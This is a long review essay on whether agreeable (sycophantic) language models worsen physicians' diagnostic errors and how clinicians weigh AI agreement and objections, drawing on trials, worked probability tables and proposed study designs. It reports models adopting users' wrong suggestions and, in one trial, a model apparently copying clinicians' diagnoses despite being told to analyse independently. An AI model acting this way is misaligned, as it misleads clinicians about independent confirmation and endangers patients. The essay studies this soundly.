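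Training a model to resist suggestions is risky if the model uses those suggestions as evidence. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But half of the suggestions were correct, and Opus 5 followed credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructions against sycophancy made models less likely to follow either users or credible sources. A model trained to resist suggestions might keep its diagnosis of heart failure even after the physician reported a swollen calf.

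To address instability, one can instead ask the model several times and look for answers that recur. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of a model's 20 runs, the share of potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. The filter also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps. It would not help against a consistent bias, such as always following the physician, because the biased answer would recur in every run.

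Until researchers know the cause, it is still safest for the physician to share her diagnosis only after the model has answered. She should keep that first answer, because the models in the study by Ping and colleagues accepted a false claim 2.8 times as often when it followed their answer as when it came with the question.

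## Does an agreeable model make the physician's error worse?

Suppose the physician types "heart failure?" and the model agrees. The man has a clot, so she was wrong before she asked, but the model's agreement could still do harm in two ways. She may miss a correction that a better second reader would have given her, or she may become less likely to find the clot than if she had asked nobody.

The argument that agreement compounds an error has four steps. First, the model's reply looks like independent confirmation. Second, this raises the physician's confidence. Third, the reply gives her fluent reasons for the wrong diagnosis. Fourth, it enters the record, where the next reader finds it. Experiments directly support parts of the first three steps, although some of the best ones did not involve physicians. The fourth step is an inference from the effects of other labels in charts.

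### What agreement is worth

The harm in mistaking an agreeable reader's answer for an independent second opinion depends on how much evidence each provides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician correctly diagnoses 70% of her patients, so the odds that she is right are 7 to 3. An independent reader agrees with 80% of her right diagnoses and 10% of her wrong ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the odds to 56 to 3, a probability of 95%. An agreeable reader agrees with 97% of her right diagnoses and 80% of her wrong ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, which raises the probability to 74%.

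| For every 1,000 patients | Independent reader | Agreeable reader |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses the reader agrees with | 560 of 700 | 679 of 700 |
| Wrong diagnoses the reader agrees with | 30 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Chance that the physician is right if the reader agrees | 95% | 74% |
| Errors flagged | 270 (90%) | 60 (20%) |
| Right diagnoses questioned | 140 | 21 |

A physician who mistakes the agreeable reader for the independent one will be 95% sure when she should be 74% sure. The agreeable reader also flags only 20% of her errors, compared with 90% for the independent one. If she learned that the reader was agreeable, she could correct her confidence, but the reader still wouldn't flag any more of her errors.

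Whether she is worse off than if she had asked nobody depends on how her confidence affects what she does next. Suppose she orders a scan unless she is at least 90% sure, and the scan always gives the right answer. Without a second reader she is 70% sure, so she scans everyone and finds all 300 errors. With the independent reader she skips the scan for 590 patients and misses 30 errors. If she mistakes the agreeable reader for an independent one, she skips it for 919 patients and misses 240. If she accounts for how readily it agrees, she still scans everyone, so asking it does no harm.

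The assumption of 80% agreement with wrong diagnoses is pessimistic for current models. The models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested adopted even a plausible wrong belief from a patient in only about 32% of conversations. Suppose a reader behaves like the independent one, except that it switches to the physician's diagnosis in 32% of the cases where it would have disagreed. It then agrees with 86% of her right diagnoses and 39% of her wrong ones, so it flags 61% of her errors. When it agrees, she has an 84% chance of being right, and mistaking it for an independent reader makes her overconfident by 11 points. For a model as compliant as GPT-4o, which nearly always gave in when a clinician argued, 80% may be too low.

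The table may also understate how often an independent reader agrees with a wrong diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, one group of physicians could not see the program's suggestions. In 19 of the 47 consultations where the program was wrong, these physicians still made the same mistake. If an independent reader agreed with 40% of wrong diagnoses instead of 10%, a diagnosis it agreed with would have an 82% chance of being correct.

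In another experiment, physicians were right closer to 95% of the time when the model agreed with them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer multiple-choice questions before seeing a model's answer, and the physicians were right 70.8% of the time. According to the published counts, the model was right in 473 of the 521 cases where the physician was right, and wrong in 44 of the 215 where the physician was wrong. Even if the model chose the physician's wrong answer in all 44, the physician would have been right in about 91% of the cases where they agreed. Real patients have more than a handful of possible diagnoses, so these figures may not carry over to a ward.

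### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of having a model answer before or after the clinician. The participants were 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings), nearly all of them internists. Each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The model was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions for working with clinicians.

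One group of 27 clinicians saw the model's analysis before answering. The other group, of 43, answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. They then pasted the case and their answers into the model, read its reply and decided whether to revise. Graders who did not know where the answers came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps.

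| | Average score | Gain over ordinary resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with ordinary resources | 75% | |
| Clinicians first, then the model | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| Model first, then the clinicians | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| Model alone | 87% or 90% | |

The paper's figure for the model alone is 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results section, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion, which may be where the 90% comes from. All three are based on only 30 answers.

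Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders (3.0 points higher when the model went first, confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The model was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's input, but the person running the sessions noticed that it seemed to be using the clinician's answers in that analysis. The researchers took 29 cases from each group and checked the model's list against diagnoses that clinicians had written without its help. The list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, and in 3% when the model went first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

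The sample was small, came from only two of the six cases, and was not part of the original plan. But the difference between 48% and 3%, or 14 instances against one, is very unlikely to be due to chance. Lopez and colleagues later reused the trial's cases and found a similar shift with GPT-4o. The result does not show that the copied diagnoses were wrong, and many were probably right.

This is direct evidence that a reply can look independent when it isn't. The system also produced a table that marked each diagnosis as coming from the clinician, the AI or both. A diagnosis the model had copied could appear there as "both", which a clinician would naturally read as two opinions.

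The researchers did not ask the clinicians whether they read it that way, so this is an inference. Interviews about melanoma detection in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* make it plausible. Many of the clinicians interviewed used AI, or expected to use it, as a "validator" of decisions they had already made, and someone who uses a tool this way must think its agreement means something.

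The trial cannot show how much the copying lowered scores, because the two orders differ both in whether the model has seen the clinician's answer and in whether the clinician has seen the model's. The model scored higher than the clinicians, so a clinician who saw its answer first could gain simply by adopting it. The 8.9-point advantage may have come from that, from the model's greater independence, or from both.

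### Does agreement raise confidence?

Nearly all the clinicians in the trial (96% in one group and 97% in the other) agreed that seeing the model's recommendations increased their confidence in their lists of diagnoses. Some of that confidence was deserved, because their lists had improved. But they answered the question only once for the whole session, so their responses can't isolate the effect of the model agreeing with them. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that varies whether the model agrees.

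Two researchers at Princeton did this with a task that was not medical. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, begin with a mathematical argument that even a perfectly rational person can be misled. She has seen some evidence, d₀, and tells a chatbot the hypothesis she favours. An unbiased chatbot would give her a new example, d₁, from the world as it is, and enough such examples would lead her to the truth. An agreeable chatbot picks an example that fits her hypothesis. If she updates by Bayes' rule as though the example came from the world, then on average

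p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is any hypothesis, and the average is taken over all the hypotheses people might start with, weighted by their probability, and over all the examples the chatbot might choose. As a group, people get no closer to the truth, but each person becomes surer of her own hypothesis because she keeps seeing examples that fit it. This happens even without confirmation bias if she is wrong about how the chatbot chose its examples, just as the physician in the calculation is wrong about how the reader reached its answer.

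To test this, they asked 557 members of the public to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

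| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

For someone who guessed "increases by two", 8, 10, 12 would fit and 2, 8, 14 would not. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm the participant's rule. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking but was not told how to choose sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Choosing evidence to fit the participant's guess therefore seems to have mattered more than flattery.

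The effect on confidence is clearer than the effect on accuracy. Participants who saw sequences chosen to fit their rule found the true rule less often than those who saw sequences chosen to break it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups differed in confidence mostly because sequences that broke the rule lowered it, while sequences that fit the rule raised it only a little. This suggests that an agreeable model harms the physician mainly by leaving her initial confidence unchallenged.

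The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether agreement is worse than no advice. Of the participants given random sequences, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those given confirming sequences, which may have distorted the comparison between the two groups. Guessing a number rule also carries no risk, unlike diagnosis, and a physician has years of training to weigh against what a chatbot tells her.

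In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as investing money or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first chatted for a few minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

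The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between people who leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, and errors on questions with a correct answer shrank by 0.12. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. It apparently helped because the other 38% of considerations included points people had overlooked.

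The researchers also tested a version instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. The supporting share rose to 77%, and the movement away from people's leanings almost disappeared. This version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. More agreement brought more confidence and probably less accuracy, as expected from the four-step argument. But it did not push people significantly further in the direction they were leaning than no chat did.

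Evidence from clinicians is weaker. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied 28 pathology professionals who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with an image-analysis program. Participants gave the program's estimate more weight, and reported more confidence in their answers, when it was close to their own wrong estimate. The analysis included only cases that ended in error, so it does not show how often agreement caused an error. The program was also not a language model and is now mainly of historical interest.

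Rosbach and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them changed a wrong judgement after an AI tool had confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors. This figure measures missed corrections. It does not show that the tool made anything worse, because most of the physicians would presumably have kept the same wrong judgement without it.

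A more recent study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found that clinicians were somewhat more confident with a decision-support system than without it (p = 0.058). Their confidence did not depend on whether the system was right.

### Reasons for the wrong diagnosis

A model that agrees usually gives reasons, so the physician ends up with a better-written case for heart failure than the one in her head. For the man in the example, the model might write that six years of heart failure, breathlessness and a high blood test result all point to fluid in the lungs. Each statement is reasonable, but all three findings would also be unsurprising if he had a clot.

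Explanations and sources can make clinicians more willing to accept a program's answer. *AI Consilium (2026)* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the accompanying diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an older study of an image classifier, adding explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by an average of 12%.

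In an experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a model cited sources for its answers, and physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Nobody randomly assigned how convincing the sources looked, so the physicians' ratings may partly reflect how persuasive they already found the answer. The model's output also contradicted the physician in these cases. If a plausible source can lead physicians to abandon a right answer, it could probably also help them keep a wrong one, but this is an inference. Testing it would require comparing agreement alone with agreement supported by reasons.

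### What the next reader sees

Suppose the physician writes "heart failure, AI review agrees" in the chart, and the ward team gives the chart to its own model, which also agrees. A ward doctor who treats the two models as independent readers will multiply the physician's odds by 8 twice and be more than 99% sure of heart failure. If both models are as agreeable as the one in the calculation, the probability is about 77%. That figure assumes the second model's agreement adds as much as the first's, but it adds less if the second model is repeating what is already in the chart.

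The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. The study of triage notes by Ly and colleagues suggests that a few words in an earlier note can affect what a later clinician does. Words attributed to a model might have more influence than a nurse's note, or less if the ward team distrusts software. The record could even help if the physician pastes in the model's full list, with a clot in third place, because the ward team would then see an alternative that her own note would have left out.

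### The case that agreement does little harm

Physicians are usually right, and agreeing with a correct diagnosis does little harm. In the calculation, the agreeable reader questions only 21 correct diagnoses, while the independent one questions 140. Each of those 140 patients might have an unnecessary scan, or lose a correct diagnosis if the physician gives in. For a physician who is right 95% of the time, the same independent reader would raise 190 false alarms for every 45 errors it caught.

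The trial by Everett and colleagues is the strongest evidence on this side. Clinicians who went first gained 6.8 points even though the model often repeated their diagnoses. Its reply contained five diagnoses and seven next steps, so it could include things they had not thought of. The chatbot in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann seems to have helped for a similar reason.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, reports that wrong advice often made diagnoses worse but also tended to lower users' confidence. A physician who suspects the advice is wrong can question it, but she has much less reason to suspect it when it matches her own opinion.

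An average gain can also hide harm to the patients whose diagnoses were wrong. In the group that went first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. When a model endorses an error, the clinician keeps her answer and her score stays the same, so that 8% does not measure the harm from agreement. After reading the model's reply, clinicians still lacked full marks on these items in 58 of 146 cases. Everett and colleagues do not report how often the model had repeated the clinician's mistake in those 58 cases.

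Good lists helped the models tested by Lopez and colleagues more than misleading lists harmed them. This is not very reassuring, because a physician who supplies the correct diagnosis already has it and gains little when the model repeats it.

On this evidence, asking a model is probably better on average than asking nobody, even if the model leans towards the physician's view. Asking the same model without revealing that view is probably better still. We still don't know whether physicians who start out wrong do worse with a model that leans towards their view than with no advice.

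### Measuring the harm directly

A trial could settle this if every physician, before receiving any help, wrote down a diagnosis and the probability that it was right. The researchers would then randomly assign each case to one of three conditions. In the first, the model would see the findings and the physician's diagnosis. In the second, the same model would see only the findings and answer in the same format. In the third, the physician would spend the same time reconsidering the case alone.

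The main result should come from the cases where the physician was wrong at the start. Researchers would record how many errors she corrected, how her stated probability changed, and whether she ordered a test that could have exposed her mistake. If she corrected fewer errors with the informed model than with the uninformed one, the informed model's agreeableness had prevented some corrections. If she corrected fewer with the informed model than when she worked alone, the model had made her error worse. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a study of lung cancer treatment, already counts "false confirmation" errors as a separate category.

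The researchers should also count the correct diagnoses that physicians abandoned in each condition, since an independent model may lead them to abandon more. Telling half the physicians whether the model had seen their diagnosis would show whether knowing this makes them discount its agreement. Removing the explanations from half the replies would test whether fluent reasons add to the effect. A second group of physicians could then diagnose the same patients from the resulting notes, with or without the line about the AI review, to test whether the error passes to later physicians through the record.

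Such a trial would need to be larger than the one by Everett and colleagues, in which the clinicians who went first completed 146 cases. If physicians corrected 45% of their errors with the uninformed model and 30% with the informed one, detecting that difference with the usual 80% power would take about 160 initially wrong cases in each condition. If physicians start out wrong 30% of the time, each condition would need about 540 cases in total, and more in practice because answers from the same physician tend to be similar.

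## Do clinicians accept advice that contradicts them?

A model that judges from the findings alone will sometimes contradict the physician. If the breathless man has a clot and the model suggests one, the suggestion helps him only if she takes it seriously enough to order a scan. If he does have heart failure, she should consider the same suggestion and reject it. A model that disagrees is therefore useful only if physicians accept its correct objections more often than its incorrect ones.

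Research on this seems to point in opposite directions. Experiments on advice find that people stick too closely to their own opinions, which would make physicians ignore good objections. Studies of medical software find automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny.

### How much weight people give to advice

In a typical experiment on advice, people answer a question, see somebody else's answer, and then answer again. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measures how far they move towards the adviser:

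weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

One of his questions was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student says 1905, sees an adviser's answer of 1830 and changes her own to 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two answers, so the weight is 0.27. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given her the correct answer.

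Thirty students answered 15 such questions, with a bonus for accuracy. Their advisers were other students who knew about as much. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, when 0.44 would have been best. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found this tendency to underweight advice and called it egocentric discounting.

Although the students discounted the advice, seeing one other answer reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, and giving the advice more weight would have reduced it only slightly further. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* also defends discounting as a sensible habit, because trusting people too readily can be harmful outside the laboratory.

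A model's objection can help the patient even if the physician heavily discounts it, because it can change her estimate of a disease's probability without changing her leading diagnosis. If she suspects heart failure and puts the probability of a clot at 10%, the model estimates 70%, and she gives its advice a weight of 0.27, her estimate rises to 26%. She still thinks heart failure is more likely, but 26% is high enough to justify ordering a scan.

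Better-informed students gave advice less weight than the others (0.20 against 0.33). In a second experiment, the better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and only 0.17 to advice far from it. Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, and people who know more have more reasons. If so, an experienced physician will find it easy to dismiss a tool that outputs "clot" without giving reasons. She may also resist more than the students, who answered in private and had nobody to justify themselves to, because if she has already told the family that it is heart failure, she would have to take that back.

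### Programs from before language models

Some earlier medical programs critiqued a physician's reasoning or treatment plan, an approach Everett and colleagues later drew on. Others suggested diagnoses from the findings the physician entered. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two programs of the second kind, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, with 216 internists, residents and senior medical students. Each participant listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, then consulted a program and revised the list.

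The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. Participants added it to 232 lists, about 20% of those that had lacked it, and dropped it from 117, about 15% of those that had included it. The study had no group that revised its lists without a program, so a second look at the case may account for some of the changes.

Physicians also had to choose to consult diagnostic programs, and they rarely did. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) cites a trial in which junior doctors treating children sought and read advice from a program called Isabel only about 2% of the time.

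Kostopoulou's team therefore tested unrequested suggestions. In their study, 297 family doctors in England diagnosed nine simulated patients by asking questions online. One group had no help. Another read a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking anything. A third gave a diagnosis first and then saw which other diseases their questions had not ruled out.

Accuracy was 63% without help, 69% with the early list and 65% with the late one. Only the early list was significantly better than no help (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The researchers compared each group only with the unaided doctors, so the results do not establish that early suggestions are better than late ones. The early lists also always included the correct diagnosis, so the experiment could not show how a list that omitted it would affect accuracy.

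The early list had the advantage of not contradicting physicians, because they read it before settling on a diagnosis. A later study, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), built the list into the software that doctors used for patient records, where it appeared as soon as they entered the reason for the visit. In consultations with actors as patients, 34 family doctors were right 58.3% of the time with the list and 49.5% without it. Their certainty also rose with the list, from 7.6 to 8.0 out of 10, so they were still overconfident.

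### Good advice from a language model

The best-known early trial with a language model is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only ordinary resources. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the trial is still often cited as an example of physicians failing to benefit from good advice.

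*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the reason the physicians failed to benefit. They may have asked poor questions and received poor answers. Everett and colleagues report that about a third of them had never used generative AI. Their own trial used the same cases and did find a benefit. In another trial, 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 on questions about managing patients, though they took about two minutes longer per case.

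Chanda and colleagues recorded what dermatology physicians thought before seeing a model's advice, which makes it possible to tell whether physicians rejected good advice. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). In the other 61, the physician still gave a wrong answer after seeing the correct one.

### Deliberately wrong advice

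A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), tested the opposite problem, that physicians may accept advice that is wrong. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

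Physicians who received the flawed set chose the correct diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% among those who received the unaltered set. These averages include three cases where both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, accuracy on the other three fell by about 29 points, from roughly 90% to 62%, so most physicians still chose the correct diagnosis when the recommendation was wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some may never have seen the error.

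The trial had no group without a model, so part of the fall may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm done by bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

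An experiment with radiologists found a larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
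|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows strong automation bias, which experience reduced but did not remove. The middle column shows that radiologists also departed from correct suggestions about a fifth of the time, and this proportion was almost the same at every level of experience. The more experienced radiologists were therefore better at resisting wrong suggestions without rejecting more of the right ones.

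Those experiments used simulated advice, but physicians also accept wrong advice in practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs. Advice can also reach physicians through their patients. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, in which some patients could consult a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards tests, and their care shifted the same way. The physicians may have found the advice convincing or simply given patients what they asked for.

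### How both problems can occur together

The physicians in Chanda's study ignored 36% of the model's good corrections. In the 48 cases where they were right and the model was wrong, they gave up their own answer 17 times, or 35%. They therefore relied on the model too little in some cases and too much in others.

These findings are compatible because they concern different cases. A physician can ignore good advice when she is wrong and the tool is right, or follow bad advice, which is automation bias, when she is right and the tool is wrong. If she is poor at telling good objections from bad ones, she will make both mistakes. Urging her to trust the tool more would reduce the first and increase the second.

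On average, the physicians in Chanda's study trusted the model too little. They were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% after seeing its answers, but the published counts imply that they would have reached 87.5% by copying it every time. They would also have lost all 48 of the correct answers they gave where the model was wrong, and copying a less accurate model would have helped much less.

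Which mistake is more common seems to depend partly on who receives the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often. Students also benefited most from the programs Friedman and colleagues tested. Advice can add more to what less knowledgeable people already know, but they are also less able to check whether it is right.

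A physician's confidence probably matters in a similar way. If she is sure a patient has heart failure, she will tend to discount an objection, and physicians are often nearly as sure when they are wrong as when they are right. People also defer more to software when its output is hard to verify, so a difficult case could make a physician accept bad advice as well as good.

Everett and colleagues suspect that a model's answer influences clinicians more when they see it before finishing their own assessment. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion while rating each mammogram, whereas Chanda's physicians answered before seeing the advice. This might help explain why the radiologists yielded more to wrong advice, but the tasks and tools also differed.

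Reasons make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. The sources that Chanda's model cited seem to have worked in both directions.

| Physician's view of the sources | Adopted the model's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the model | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the model | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

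Physicians who found a source convincing accepted the model's wrong answers almost as readily as its right ones. Trusting an answer with a supporting source was reasonable, since the model was right on 92.9% of such questions and 65.8% of the rest. Adding visual explanations may not solve this problem. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

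The tool's track record should also affect whether clinicians accept its advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people quickly form a view of an adviser, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. But a physician on a ward seldom learns whether she or the tool was right. If she dismisses the model's suggestion of a clot and nobody ever scans the patient, she may remember the suggestion as a false alarm.

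### Asking for a finding and an early commitment

One way to present a disagreement is to name the finding that would settle it, such as a difference between the breathless man's calves. This gives the physician a reason for the objection, which Yaniv's explanation suggests she needs. Unlike a cited source, the finding comes from the patient. If the calves are equally thick, she has some evidence against the clot and can more safely keep her diagnosis.

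Existing results support this only indirectly. People defer more when advice is hard to verify, which suggests that an easy check would help them reject bad advice. But Chanda's results show that a plausible reason can mislead, and a badly chosen finding could do the same. A trial should therefore include wrong objections and compare three versions of each: one with no reason, one with a written argument, and one with a finding to check.

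Another proposal is for physicians to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's. Physicians who do this can still benefit from the model's advice. Those in Chanda's study all answered first and improved, as did the group in the trial by Everett and colleagues that answered before seeing the model's analysis. But committing first may reduce the benefit, since late suggestions had no significant benefit in Kostopoulou's study, and clinicians in Everett's trial made better final decisions when they saw the model's analysis first.

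Those results mostly measure the value of good advice. The argument for committing to a diagnosis first is that it might protect physicians from bad advice, but none of these experiments tested this by varying whether physicians committed before or after seeing a tool set up to give wrong advice. The physician could reduce the drawback of committing first by writing her diagnosis and its probability somewhere private. She would then have a record of her own judgement without having to defend it to the ward team.

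The software could show a few dangerous causes of breathlessness when the man arrived. The clinician would then examine him and write down her diagnosis before the model gave its own answer. This would combine Kostopoulou's early reminder with a later check, though the two might work less well together than their separate results suggest.

### False alarms and when to stay silent

Any tool that disagrees with physicians will sometimes flag a correct diagnosis. How much harm this does depends heavily on how often the physician is right before seeing its advice. Take the invented independent reader from the discussion of agreement, which flags 90% of wrong diagnoses and 20% of right ones. Suppose it always names the right disease when it flags a wrong diagnosis, and physicians respond as Chanda's did, accepting 64% of right objections and 35% of wrong ones.

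| For every 1,000 patients | Physician right 70% of the time | Physician right 95% of the time | Right 95% of the time, tool with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right objections | 270 | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong objections | 140 | 190 | 38 |
| Errors corrected | 174 | 29 | 19 |
| Right diagnoses abandoned | 50 | 67 | 13 |
| Net change in right diagnoses | +124 | −38 | +6 |

The tool greatly helps the weaker physician but makes the stronger one worse. The stronger physician has few errors to correct, so most of the objections she sees are wrong. To do as well as she would without the tool, she could accept no more than about 15% of those wrong objections. She might manage that, since the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues did.

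The last column shows what could happen if the tool objected only when its confidence was fairly high. In this example, the threshold removes four fifths of the wrong objections and a third of the right ones, which makes the tool slightly helpful. But the physician now gets no objection to 20 of her 50 errors, up from five. She would have to know not to take the lack of an objection as agreement.

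Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related design in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In their trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three other language models' ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

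Physicians saw every recommendation, and the design changed how much they scrutinized each one, so the study did not test a tool that withholds recommendations. The result also doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light produced the effect. Researchers had inserted the errors, and other models may detect inserted errors more easily than the mistakes that models tend to share. A green light on a shared mistake would make the physician less likely to question it.

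The probability at which a tool makes a suggestion should depend on the disease. Suppose missing a clot is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan. Suggesting a scan is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a clot is above about 5%, even if the scan will probably find no clot. For a disease that is harmless to miss for a week, the threshold should be much higher.

The type of recommendation also matters. A false alarm may leave the man without his diuretic if the tool recommends changing the diagnosis from heart failure to a clot, but it takes only a minute of the physician's time if the tool recommends comparing his calves. Even so, a physician who gets 190 false alarms for every 45 correct alerts will probably stop comparing calves. The hospital could at least tell her about the scans that found a clot after she had dismissed the idea, because otherwise she will remember mainly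 the false alarms.
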